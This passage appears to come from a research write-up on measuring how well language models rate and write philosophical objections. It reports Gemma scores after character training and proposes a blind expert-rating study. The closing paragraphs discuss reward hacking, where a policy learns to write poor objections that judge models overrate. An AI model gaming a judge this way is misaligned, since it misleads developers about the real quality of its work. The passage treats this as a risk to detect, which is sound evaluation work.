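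| Model | Before training | After training, 12 versions | After training on an unrelated character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.355 | 0.341–0.357 | 0.378 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.318 | 0.310–0.324 | 0.347 |

All the cautious versions scored within the margin of error of the original model. The unrelated character, who looks after a small town's mineral collection, made both models slightly worse at rating objections. Dhoot and colleagues didn't use LMCA to test whether the models' own objections got better or worse.

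That would require the method Cooper and colleagues use for newly written objections, in which a second model rates each objection using three expert-rated ones as a guide. They hope to expand the Conceptual Reasoning Index to include a measure of how well models write arguments.

A developer could use this procedure before and after training a policy against the fine-tuned judge. The positions would need to be new to both the judge and the policy, and the objections would need to be about the same length. The untrained model should also write objections with LMCA's rubric in its prompt, to show whether training improves objections more than clear instructions do.

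The second model should come from a different family than the training judge, but even then it might miss reward hacking. A policy trained against a judge may learn to write a kind of bad objection that judges in general overrate, and the three rated examples may include nothing like it. The ratings may be accurate for ordinary objections but wrong for these.

Experts would therefore have to rate some of the objections without knowing which model wrote them. If they prefer the trained policy's objections 60% of the time, a study would need about 200 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting that preference. At the 5 to 15 minutes that LMCA's raters need for a short text, rating each of the 400 objections in those pairs once would take 33 to 100 hours, less than half of the 225 hours the research-plan study needed.
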